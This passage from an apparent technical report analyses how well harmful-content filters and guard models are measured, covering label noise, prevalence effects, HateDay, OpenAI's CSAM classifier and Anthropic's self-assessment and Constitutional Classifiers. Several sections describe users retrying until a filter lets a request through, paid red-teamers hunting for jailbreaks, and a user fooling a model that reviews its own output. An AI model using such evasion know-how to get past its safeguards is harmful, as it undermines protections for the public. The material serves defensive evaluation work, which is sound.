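Overlooking harmful messages distorts the estimates less than labelling benign messages as harmful. If annotators overlooked 10% of harmful messages and made no other mistakes, a perfect filter would have a measured recall of 100% and a measured precision of 90%.

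Dobi and colleagues give a formula for correcting prevalence. If a labeller has recall $r$ and false-positive rate $f$, and finds a prevalence of $\pi_L$, the true prevalence is:

$$\pi = \frac{\pi_L - f}{r - f}$$

In the example, $\pi_L$ is 0.5995%, and the formula recovers the true prevalence of 0.1%. But the developer has to know $f$ very accurately. Using 0.45% instead of 0.5% gives a prevalence of 0.15%, and using 0.55% gives 0.05%. Measuring $f$ to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 harmless messages with reliable labels.

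Reviewing every positive label a second time usually takes less work. In the example, this adds 5,995 labels, or 0.6% of the original work. If the second reviewer also mislabels 0.5% of harmless messages, independently of the first, only 25 wrong positives remain, and a perfect filter would have a measured recall of 98%. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Dobi and colleagues report that their labeller's false positives are mostly borderline material, which a second reviewer may well misjudge too. If the second reviewer repeated half of the mistakes, a perfect filter's measured recall would be only 29%.

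Reviewers also have to check the filter's apparent successes. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the developers of a safety filter reviewed 1,420 cases where it disagreed with public benchmarks. They attributed 51.5% of these disagreements, and 77% of the apparent misses, to labelling mistakes. Benchmark labels probably are that poor in places, but the developers were judging their own filter, and a review limited to disagreements can only raise its score. If the filter and the benchmark both wrongly call a message harmful, the message still counts as a catch. Reviewing every message labelled harmful, whether or not the filter flagged it, avoids this bias.

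### When annotators disagree

Reviewing labels a second time works best when there is a right answer. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, one annotator labelled 500 comments twice and agreed with their own earlier labels 97–98% of the time, but marked nearly 10% as "maybe". A second annotator agreed with the first about 90% of the time. *ToxiFrench* treats 90% as the highest accuracy any classifier could reach on the dataset. That limit seems too strict, because a classifier could learn one annotator's habits and match their labels more closely than another person would.

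Annotators often agree less on finer distinctions. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 for sorting posts into hateful, offensive and neutral. In *ToxiREX* (2026), kappa for whether a comment was toxic ranged from 0.32 to 0.60. These figures come from material where toxicity is common or hard to judge, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary traffic, where most harmless messages are easy to classify.

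Many disagreements between annotators come from different standards rather than mistakes. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that annotators had split between "hateful" and "offensive", comparing the words each annotator had highlighted as evidence. In 73% of pairs who chose different labels, the two annotators had highlighted largely the same words. They disagreed about where offensive language becomes hateful. Adding more annotators and taking a majority vote would produce a single label without resolving that disagreement.

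A developer can check whether disagreement between annotators explains a filter's misses by calculating recall twice, once counting only messages that every annotator called harmful and once counting those that any annotator did. If the filter catches 95% of the unanimous cases but 60% of the wider group, most of its misses are probably disputed, and clarifying the policy may help more than adding labels. If it catches only 60% of the unanimous cases, disagreement can't explain those misses.

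## Do results from toxicity and abuse detection carry over to language-model filters?

Much of the advice about rare harms comes from research on classifiers for toxic and abusive posts, which began years before chatbots needed filters. But even within abuse detection, a classifier's score on one collection of posts poorly predicts its score on another. With language models, the text, the harms and users' behavior are also different.

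### Datasets built by searching for abuse

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) distinguished two ways that the builders of six widely used datasets had collected likely positives. Some started with a random sample and added likely abusive posts. Others used biased sampling, searching from the start for words or topics that attract abuse.

Biased sampling produced the collection of about 16,000 tweets that Arango and colleagues later re-examined. It contained many arguments about women in sport, so words like "football" and "commentator" appeared almost only in abusive tweets. Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this collection and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier flagged 70% of them, although at most about 5% were abusive.

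They also trained the same kind of classifier on each dataset and tested it on the others. These are some of the macro F1 scores:

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Tested on Wikipedia comments | Tested on near-random tweets | Tested on the sport-heavy tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 88.2 | – | 85.8 | 60.3 |
| Near-random tweets | 87.3 | 84.7 | – | 64.8 |
| Sport-heavy tweets | 80.5 | 61.2 | 60.9 | – |

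Classifiers trained on either the Wikipedia comments or the near-random tweets also performed well on the other dataset, despite the change of platform. The builders of both datasets had started from random samples. Part of the drop in performance between other pairs of datasets may come from differences in the share of abusive posts, which was 10% in the Wikipedia comments, 14% in the near-random tweets and 35% in the sport-heavy tweets.

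The 2021 review *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* collected similar results. Two kinds of neural network lost more than 30 points of macro F1 when researchers tested them on a different Twitter dataset, and BERT, an early pretrained language model, lost between 2 and 30. Researchers disagreed about why models trained on some datasets transfer better. Some credited a larger share of abusive posts, while Wiegand and colleagues credited less biased sampling and more openly abusive wording. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) added that collecting posts by keyword lowers the share of offensive posts that are abusive, because it brings in a lot of harmless swearing.

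All of these studies compared one enriched dataset with another. None could show how a detector would do on a platform's ordinary posts.

### HateDay

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, drew 240,000 random tweets posted in the 24 hours starting on 21 September 2022, with 20,000 in each of eight languages and 20,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. Three annotators labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful.

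The researchers then tested popular open-source hate-speech detectors, Google's Perspective API and two small language models from 2024 on HateDay. For comparison, they also ran them on existing academic datasets and on HateCheck, a set of short examples written to test particular abilities. Average precision across all detectors, languages and countries was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the academic datasets and 9.4% on HateDay.

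The best detector for each language or country did better than that, but results varied widely:

| Tweets | Share hateful | Average precision, academic datasets | Average precision, HateDay |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.4% | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| German | 1.0% | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | 0.3% | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| United States | 0.5% | 58.9% | 12.3% |
| India | 1.7% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Nigeria | 0.3% | 65.7% | 30.9% |

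No detector reached 50% precision and 50% recall at the same threshold in any of the twelve samples. The highest F1 was 47%, on tweets from India.

Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that didn't attack anyone for belonging to a group, such as "Stop spewing rubbish, fool," an example from Tonneau and colleagues. Such tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones and made up an average of 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. In five of the twelve samples, they outnumbered hateful tweets at the very top of the ranking. Other false alarms quoted hateful language in order to report or question it.

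Hate against political groups was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two thirds of the languages and countries, and it was over-represented among the hate that detectors missed in ten of twelve samples. Tonneau and colleagues measured how closely the targets covered by academic datasets matched the targets of real hate in each place. Average precision was higher where the match was closer (a correlation of 0.76), but it was not significantly related to the number of labelled examples. This suggests that more data won't help much if the data cover the wrong targets, though with only twelve places to compare, the correlation is suggestive at best.

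### How much of the drop comes from prevalence?

Because average precision depends on prevalence, the drop from 40% to 9.4% combines the effect of rarer hate with any loss in the ability to distinguish hateful posts from others. Comparing ROC AUC, or recall at the same false-positive rate, on both kinds of data would help separate the two. Tonneau and colleagues report neither measure for the academic datasets and don't give the share of hateful posts in them.

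HateDay ranks tweets by score and calculates how much of the hate human reviewers would find by reading from the top. Because over 99% of the tweets were not hateful, reading the top 10% is close to accepting a 10% false-positive rate, so the share of hate found approximates recall at that rate. Reviewers would find 70–90% of the hate in most samples, but only 40% in Turkish. If they read only the top 1%, they would find 20–40% in most samples.

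A simple model fits these figures. Suppose the scores of hateful tweets and other tweets follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres two standard deviations apart. Recall is then 37% at a false-positive rate of 1% and 76% at 10%. The only thing that changes in this table is how common hate is:

| Share of posts that are hateful | Average precision of the same detector |
|---|---|
| 0.4% | 16% |
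| 0.7% | 22% |
| 1.7% | 35% |
| 4% | 50% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 33% | 87% |

The detectors in the review analysis, one per sample, had a mean average precision of 20% on HateDay and 48% on the academic datasets. In the model, raising prevalence from 0.7% to 4% is enough to produce that difference. Academic datasets usually contain far more hate than that. Even the least abusive of Wiegand and colleagues' six datasets was almost 10% abusive. So prevalence alone could explain the whole difference, and these detectors may even have separated the classes better on ordinary tweets than on academic datasets. That could be because keyword searches filled the academic datasets with harmless posts that look hateful, or because the datasets used conflicting definitions.

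This calculation is rough because it averages over very different places and assumes bell curves. Some samples were tiny, with only 31 hateful tweets from Kenya. But it shows that the figures of 40% and 9.4% aren't enough to conclude that detectors get worse at recognizing hate on real traffic. HateDay shows more directly that they recognize it poorly on real traffic. They find 20–40% of hate at a false-positive rate of about 1%, which is far below the 90% in this report's running example, whatever the prevalence.

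Prevalence also complicates comparisons between places. About 0.4% of English tweets are hateful, compared with 1.7% of Indian ones, and that difference alone would raise the model's average precision from 16% to 35%. The actual average precision rose from 10% to 43%, so the better match between academic and real targets in India can explain only part of the gap.

### From classifying to ranking

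Reading a tenth of all English tweets would have meant reviewing 5.1 million a day. A larger study by the same team, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, examined whether this was feasible, using 540,000 tweets from the same day. The top 3.2% of tweets by score contained half of the hateful ones, so hate was about 16 times as common there as in the whole sample. The language model GPT-5.1, which gave only a yes-or-no answer, had high recall but very low precision.

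The researchers simulated reviewers who read tweets in order of a combined score for hatefulness and early engagement (likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes). Two thirds of hateful tweets had no early engagement, and the 11% with the most received 80% of the total. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hate would have cost about 7.9% of Twitter's annual revenue, while having people review 80% of hateful tweets would have cost 16.6%. Recall gives every hateful tweet equal weight, so it doesn't capture this difference. A language-model filter might likewise miss a few requests that matter much more than the rest, but engagement wouldn't identify them, since a private answer to one person can be dangerous.

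### Machine text and human posts

Most abuse detectors were trained on people's posts, but a language-model filter may have to classify text that a model wrote. In *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, Zhang and Ren (2025) trained a self-harm detector on posts from two Reddit forums, one for people with suicidal thoughts and one for teenagers, labeling each post by its forum. They then tested it on 20,000 prompts and responses from a company's language-model logs. Their reported rates imply that 89 of these were about self-harm.

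The second column of figures below shows what would have happened on the logs if only prevalence had changed:

| | Reddit posts | Logs, if only prevalence had changed | Logs, actual result | Logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share positive | 49% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 96.0% | 36.0% | 93.3% |
| False-positive rate | 1.77% | 1.77% | 0.37% | 0.09% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 19.5% | 30.2% | 82.2% |
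| F1 | 97.1% | 32% | 33% | 87.4% |

F1 fell from 97% to 33%, almost exactly as far as the change in prevalence alone would have lowered it. (Zhang and Ren report 16.4%, which is half of what their precision and recall imply.) But the detector missed 57 of the 89 positive items and raised 74 false alarms. At its original error rates, it would have missed about four and raised about 350. The increase in misses and the drop in false alarms happened to cancel out in F1, so someone who corrected the Reddit score for prevalence would have predicted the right F1 but badly underestimated the misses.

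Zhang and Ren blame the poor performance on false refusals. In their data, though, misses seem to have been the bigger problem, because the false-positive rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit. Lowering the threshold would recover some of the lost recall, but probably not all. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, returning to a false-positive rate of 1.77% would raise recall only to about 59%.

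The researchers proposed two explanations and ran five experiments on causes and remedies. The first explanation was that machine text differs from human text. To test it, they paraphrased the Reddit test posts with T5, a small language model, and ran the original detector on the paraphrases. Recall dropped from 96% to 70%, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. More than 98% of the paraphrases scored above 0.8 out of 1 on an automatic measure of how closely their meaning matched the originals.

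That shows rewording alone can hurt a detector, but a paraphrased Reddit post is not much like a chatbot's answer. High similarity to the original post also doesn't guarantee that the label still applies. In one published example, the paraphrase leaves out the sentence where the writer says they feel alone.

Zhang and Ren's second hypothesis was that people use language models for a much wider range of subjects than the training posts covered. To test it, they ran the detector on the logs, had people check what it flagged, and added the false alarms to the training data as a third class. The retrained detector missed 6 of the 89 positive items and raised 18 false alarms. A two-class version trained with those false alarms in place of the teenagers' posts missed 4 and raised 28. The last comparison, on public benchmarks, gave high accuracy but low precision and recall, which they attributed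 partly to labelling errors.

The retraining results support the second hypothesis more strongly than the paraphrases support the first. Adding harmless examples raised recall by a surprisingly large amount, and the researchers don't explain why. They don't say whether they kept the logs used for retraining separate from the 20,000 test items, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They also kept only test items on which all five annotators agreed, which probably made the test easier than real traffic.

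*HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate-speech detectors on 7,838 passages about 34 identity groups, written by six language models. Most detectors scored higher on these passages than on human posts from another dataset, so machine-written text isn't always harder to classify. But the scores depended on which model wrote the text. Perspective's macro F1 was 0.679 on human posts, 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4.

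The class mix differed too, with 72% of the GPT-3.5 passages hateful but only 31% of the GPT-4 ones. The published figures imply that Perspective's recall was about 94% on GPT-3.5 and 98% on GPT-4, while its false-positive rate rose from 18.5% to 53.7%. To explain the false positives, Shen and colleagues point to swearing, which appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless passages and 17% of GPT-3.5's. This is the same confusion between offensive and hateful language as in HateDay, here caused by a change of model. All six models are now old, so the particular scores matter less than how much they changed from one model to the next.

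### Conversations and single posts

Abuse datasets usually label one post at a time. In a chatbot conversation, a message may look harmless unless it is read with earlier ones, so a filter that sees only the latest message can miss the harm.

*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested how well results on artificial conversations predict results on real ones. The researchers trained several detectors on conversations generated from templates, then tested them on harmful conversations written by people and on 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. Two methods that combined several warning signals into one score had a ROC AUC of 0.49 or less, which is no better than guessing. Qwen3Guard, an existing guard model, reached 0.997.

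At least one filter can therefore work on conversations, although these were only three messages long. The 222 harmless chats are also too few to establish the very low false-positive rates that live traffic requires. The other two methods failed in a way that the template conversations would not have revealed, which is a reason to be cautious about synthetic test data.

A false-positive rate per post also can't be used as a rate per conversation, because errors add up over many messages. A filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages would flag at least one message in 18% of harmless 20-message conversations if its errors were independent. Errors within a conversation tend to cluster, so the real figure would probably be lower.

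### Dangerous requests in polite language

An abuse detector could do very well on hate speech without learning anything useful for detecting requests for help making a weapon. Such a request need not contain insults and may read like a question from a chemistry student. It is dangerous because of the information it asks for.

The available evidence is indirect. Shen and colleagues removed one word at a time from their passages to see which most affected the detectors' scores. For Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and an open-source detector, the most influential words were mostly names of identity groups and derogatory words such as "inferior", neither of which appears in a polite request for dangerous instructions. Wiegand and colleagues found a similar pattern within abuse detection. The dataset with the fewest openly abusive words, where only a third of abusive posts contained one,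 had the lowest F1 (70.4, against 88.2 for the dataset with the most).

None of these studies ran an abuse detector on politely worded dangerous requests, so we can't tell from them how large the loss would be. Modern guard models are trained on such requests, but they can still detect some kinds of harm better than others. At the same threshold, Iris Content Guard caught far more requests about coercive control than about chemical weapons.

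The false alarms would also be different. A hate-speech filter mainly has to separate hate from insults, swearing and quotation, while a filter for dangerous information has to separate misuse from medicine, teaching and research. Those legitimate uses may have the same wording as misuse and differ only in purpose. Adding offensive tweets to the test set would not measure how well the filter tells them apart.

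### Different policies

Two filters can disagree about a message because their developers defined harmful content differently. HateDay and the larger follow-up show how much the definition matters, because they labelled tweets from the same day under different ones. HateDay counted attacks on political groups as hate, which made up 66% of German hate. The follow-up used Twitter's own policy, which covers characteristics such as race, religion and disability. The share of German tweets labelled hateful was 1.0% in HateDay and 0.25% in the follow-up. Perspective's average precision on German tweets was 18.8% in HateDay and 12% in the follow-up.

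A detector has an advantage when its training data and the test use the same definition. Tonneau and colleagues based part of their labelling guidelines on those used to label an existing Nigerian detector's training data. That detector had an average precision of 30.9% on Nigerian tweets, against 8.6% for Perspective, which was the best option almost everywhere else. The researchers suggest the shared definition as one reason for the gap.

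*To Jev or Not?*, a 2026 test of fast models for moderating hate speech, found that supplying a definition did not reliably improve the results, even though language models can read a policy as part of their instructions, which ought to make them easier to adapt. The paper also points out that a model may follow the definition correctly and still disagree with the dataset's label, which then counts as an error. *Digital Guardians* (2025) had the same problem with comments on German newspaper sites, because Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and the test set each used a different definition of hate speech.

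The problem is probably worse for language-model filters because they cover more kinds of harm, and each kind needs its own boundary. Policy conflicts in public benchmarks changed Iris Content Guard's ranking.

### Users who adapt

People who post abuse adapt as well. Yin and Zubiaga's review cites a study in which rare or unknown words appeared in 30% of the abusive Wikipedia comments that detectors missed and 43% of the abusive tweets they missed. But a chatbot user often learns within seconds that a filter has blocked a request, and can try again. If a filter catches 90% of harmful requests and its misses are independent, someone who makes five attempts has a 41% chance of getting at least one through. Recall per message is therefore a poor measure of how well the filter stops someone who keeps trying.

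Young (2025) tested ten guard models in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. The most accurate model's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, though the new set had a larger share of harmful prompts.

Developers can respond by updating both the filter and the test. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model in commercial use that its developers updated as new threats appeared. They built test sets for six new threats from live traffic, leaving out the examples that had prompted each update. Three of these threats had no public benchmark. After each round, the developers reran six general benchmarks to check whether the update had made the guard worse elsewhere. They added harmless items to the test sets when traffic supplied too few, so the F1 scores on these sets don't predict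 precision in use. The tests do, however, cover threats that an older fixed benchmark would miss.

### Which lessons still apply

Scores from abuse detection rarely carry over, but several of its methods do. One is to test on hard negatives chosen for the harm in question. Offensive tweets caused many of the false alarms in HateDay, and harmless log entries that the self-harm detector had wrongly flagged were useful training data. For a biology filter, the equivalent might be questions from students and doctors. A developer can find such examples by reviewing the filter's own false alarms, which are likely to include cases nobody would have thought to write.

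Representative samples matter just as much for language-model filters. *To Jev or Not?* notes that its good results on HateCheck need confirming on everyday traffic. The sample also has to include the kinds of harm that occur in use. Detectors trained on other kinds of hate often missed political hate. Similarly, a language-model filter could miss most requests about weapons, and if it were tested mainly on insults, this would have little effect on its average score.

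Researchers in abuse detection also learned to check error rates for different groups of people. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial racial bias in every dataset it tested and warned against using these datasets to take action against users. The bias tended to persist when comparing tweets that contained the same keywords. For a language-model filter, the equivalent check is to compare recall and false-positive rates across languages, dialects and the groups that messages mention.

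A filter's performance has to be measured on the kind of text it will read. On human posts, Perspective had a higher macro F1 for passages about gay people (0.804) than for passages about straight people (0.757). On the machine-written passages in Shen and colleagues' tests, the order reversed, with 0.667 for gay people and 0.834 for straight people. A developer who had checked only human posts would have expected the lower score for the wrong group.

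## How have filters on live language-model traffic been measured?

Nobody knows the true label of every message in live traffic, so a developer can't fill in the whole confusion matrix. OpenAI instead compared two filters on the same uploads. Anthropic has treated a stronger classifier's labels as correct, counted refusals on ordinary conversations, and paid people to try to get past its filters.

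### OpenAI's image classifier

Companies find known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) by hash matching, which compares an upload with digital fingerprints of images that people have already verified. New images have no fingerprint, so finding them requires a classifier. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released one, along with a model card describing how it works, how OpenAI tested it and where it is weak. ROOST, which makes free review software that works with the classifier, calls this the first model card for any CSAM classifier (*More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency*, 2026).

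Part of the evaluation used user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to contain abuse.

The doubling of precision follows from the other two figures. Suppose the existing tool flags 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, and the new one flags 520, also with 200 abusive. Precision rises from 20% to 38%, a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.92. The factor would be the same if both tools found some other number of abusive images. All 480 flags that disappear are false alarms, so false alarms fall from 800 to 320, or by 60%. They would fall by at least 48% whatever the number of abusive images.

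OpenAI didn't need F1 to make this comparison. Both tools ran on the same images, so the total number of abusive images, $H$, is the same for both and cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{new recall}}{\text{old recall}} = \frac{TP_{\text{new}}/H}{TP_{\text{old}}/H} = \frac{TP_{\text{new}}}{TP_{\text{old}}} \approx 1$$

The new tool has the same recall as the old one and fewer false alarms, so it is better on F1, on MCC and on a weighted total of errors, however heavily misses are weighted. F1 can't be calculated because nobody knows $H$, the total number of harmful items in the traffic. But it would rise from 0.32 to 0.52 if $H$ were 250 and from 0.13 to 0.16 if $H$ were 2,000, so the decision would be the same in both cases.

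But because $H$ cancels, the comparison can't give the recall of either tool. A tool that finds 200 abusive images has a recall of 80% if there are 250 and 10% if there are 2,000. To measure recall, someone would have to check images that neither tool flagged, but OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that its experts review content only when a classifier has flagged it. Sampling unflagged uploads at random would take an enormous number of labels, and nearly all the pictures reviewed would be innocent people's.

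The overlap between the two tools could give a rough answer without any new labels. If 160 of the new tool's 200 images were also among the old tool's 200, the old tool found 80% of what the new one found. If the tools missed images independently, 80% would also be the old tool's recall on all abusive images, and $H$ would be about 250. But two classifiers trained on similar past cases will probably miss many of the same images, so the real recall would be lower than 80%.

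### Precision on other platforms

ROOST notes that the model card explains why a classifier's precision on real traffic can be very different from its precision on a held-out test set. This is usually because prevalence differs between the two, as in the running example. Precision also varies between platforms, which matters for a classifier that many organizations will use.

Newsroom America reports results from three early partners. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases with drawings or animations that sexualize children.

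These numbers measure different things. The 72% is precision at a high threshold, so it doesn't show how much abuse scored below that threshold. The ban rate depends on both the classifier and invideo AI's rules, since a correct flag might not lead to a ban. SafetyKit's 90% is recall on one kind of material, and it is hard to judge without a false-positive rate, because a tool that flagged every drawing would reach 100%.

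Even the 72% precision would not hold at another company. It corresponds to odds of about 2.6 to 1 that a flag is correct. On a platform where abusive images are a tenth as common, the same error rates would give odds of 0.26 to 1, or about 20% precision. A small company that planned its review team around fal's result could get several times as many false alarms per confirmed image as it expected.

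### The gap in detection by race

OpenAI's offline tests used images that were already labelled, so they measure recall directly. OpenAI broke the results down by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) highlight that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as Black, but between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups.

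Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Even if the test had contained only 100 images tagged as Black, the 95% interval for recall would be about 52% to 70%, well below 84.5%.

A single recall figure would have hidden the problem. If a tenth of the images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 88% of the rest, overall recall would be 85%. The comparison on user uploads could also hide it, because a new tool that found 20 fewer images of Black children and 20 more of other children would find the same total. There is no sign that this happened.

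Rodriguez and colleagues write that, if the test set resembles real life, abuse of Black children could be more likely to go undetected. They credit OpenAI for publishing the figures and say it should now investigate the cause and show improvement. Other developers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can say whether their tools do better. One of the five writers, Camille François, is from ROOST, which worked with OpenAI on the launch, so their comment is not entirely independent. They still describe the gap more specifically than ROOST did in its own announcement, where it reported only weaker performance for the youngest children and some demographic groups.

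ROOST adds that OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video and that the model card calls for shared, independent benchmarks. Such benchmarks will be hard to build because US law forbids possessing or creating CSAM, even to test a safeguard, as OpenAI's 2025 post notes. OpenAI could train and evaluate its classifier on past cases only through a partnership with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that receives reports of such material.

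### Another classifier as the answer key

In Anthropic's self-assessment, Claude gets a short instruction after each reply to write a brief report on whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. Claude has just processed the conversation, so the check needs only a few more words of output. According to the Chinese news article *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (凤凰网, 2026), the check adds less than 2% to the computation.

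Zhang and colleagues scored self-assessment against a stronger classifier's flags. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall was 78% overall and 94% for high-priority conversations. This is encouraging because the conversations that self-assessment missed were mostly less urgent. If a fifth of the conversations the classifier flagged were high-priority, self-assessment would have caught 74% of the others.

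Both figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier. To see how far agreement can be from true recall, suppose that 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, and that the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and mistakenly flags 1,000 harmless ones. Self-assessment then flags 78% of these 1,800 conversations, or 1,404.

| | Truly harmful conversations caught | True recall |
|---|---|---|
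| Worst case: it agrees with all 1,000 mistakes and catches nothing else | 404 | 40% |
| Best case: it catches all 800, plus the 200 that the stronger classifier missed | 1,000 | 100% |

A real system would fall somewhere between these extremes, and probably not near either. But the 78% alone doesn't say where.

The false-positive rate has the same problem. In the best case, the 200 extra catches would count as false alarms because the answer key marks them as harmless. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods did not identify, so some of its most valuable flags could be counted as errors when measured against those methods.

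Training can also inflate agreement. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic used a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, as a teacher to write example assessments. Later training rewarded Claude for giving priority scores close to the teacher's. If the answer key matches the teacher's judgments, some of the 78% reflects how well Claude learned those judgments, including any mistaken ones. The same caution applies to a comparison of four model sizes, where recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest. Larger models may recognize more harm, or they may just match the answer key more closely on borderline conversations. Another experiment favors the first explanation, because recall on cyberattacks or fraud hardly fell when Anthropic removed all examples of that subject from the training data.

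O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, raises a different objection. When Claude reviews its own answer, a user who talked it into helping may also have convinced it that the help was harmless. A small separate classifier understands less but did not take part in the conversation. The concern is reasonable, and the agreement figure partly addresses it. If a user fools Claude both times but not the stronger classifier, the conversation counts as a miss and is already included in the 22%, so these cases go uncounted only when the user fools both.

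People could check a random sample of the stronger classifier's flags to see how many are right. They would also need to check a sample of the conversations that only self-assessment flagged, to see whether it caught harmful content that the classifier missed.

### Blocking and reviewing with the same filter

凤凰网 reports that using self-assessment to block attacks as they happen would reduce attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, because blocked users notice and try again. Anthropic runs it in the background instead. Each night the system groups the day's flags by organization, and accounts with several high-risk flags go to the safety team. In one investigation, this process found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer.

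A 1% false-positive rate is much less of a problem when flags are grouped by account. If errors are independent, an account with 100 harmless conversations in a day gets one false flag on average and has only a 0.3% chance of getting five or more. At a recall of 78%, an account with 20 harmful conversations would get about 16 flags. The number of flags makes the two accounts easy to tell apart, although a single flag on either would be weak evidence of harm.

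However, the number of flags has to be compared with the account's volume. A company that sends 10,000 harmless conversations a day would get about 100 false flags, and any fixed limit low enough to catch a small offender would also pick out that company every night. Errors also cluster in practice. For example, a crime novelist may trigger the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason.

### Refusals under Constitutional Classifiers

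Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are trained on examples that a language model generates using a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe several versions, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe their successor.

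| Version | Effect on ordinary traffic | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | Refused about 44% | All four kinds of weapon |
| 2025 improved version | False-positive rate of about 1.74% | All four kinds |
| 2025 chemical version | Raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points | Chemical weapons only |
| 2026 successor | Flagged 0.05% | All four kinds |

Counting refusals on ordinary traffic needs no labels, and because weapons requests are rare, nearly all the refusals are probably false alarms. The sample still has to be large. The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from 5,000 random conversations, so it is only about 19 extra refusals, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.24 to 0.59 points.

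A filter's average false-positive rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions. In the extreme case, if chemistry made up 1% of conversations and all the extra refusals were in chemistry, the filter would refuse 38% of chemistry conversations.

Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest recall on a test collection of attacks while keeping false positives within fixed limits on three kinds of harmless text. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed the false-positive rate to rise by up to 0.5 percentage points on conversations with several turns and to be as high as 5% on single prompts. On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts sound harmful, they allowed it to rise by up to 5 percentage points.

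Refusal counts don't measure how much harm gets through. In automated tests, the model with the 2025 chemical filter blocked 95% of attacks unlike those in its training data, compared with 14% for the model alone. The developers wrote or collected those attacks, so 95% is not the filter's recall on real traffic. Anthropic therefore also paid people to try to break the filters. About 183 people actively tested the 2025 prototype, the version that refused 44% of traffic. They tried to find one method that would get answers to ten dangerous questions. None of their 113 reports described a method that got answers to all ten, even with half the detail an unguarded model would give.

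Unlike recall per message, this measure reflects that someone who wants to build a weapon needs many correct answers. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a project has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten detailed answers only 0.6% of the time. Assuming independence favors the filter, because a method that works on one step is likely to work on others.

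Cunningham and colleagues counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight questions, and divided by the number of queries the testers sent. The older design had 13 in 695,000 queries. A new classifier that reads each reply together with the request had 2 in 226,000, a rate less than half as high. With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could be due to chance. If the two designs were equally strong, the new one would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. A further version, which first screens traffic with a filter that uses less compute, had 5 in 569,000 queries. That is almost the same rate as the second design, which makes the improvement more believable, although the testers had different questions and rewards in that round.

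### The burden on one user

Wrong flags add up over one person's messages just as they do over a long conversation. If a filter wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance that someone who sends $n$ harmless messages gets at least one wrong flag is:

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

At a false-positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has a chance of $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

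| False-positive rate | At least one wrong flag in 100 messages | In 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.38% | 32% | 98% |
| 0.05% | 4.9% | 39% |

The last two rows use the Constitutional Classifier rates as if they applied to single messages. Even at a rate of 0.05%, about two in five heavy users would have at least one harmless message blocked.

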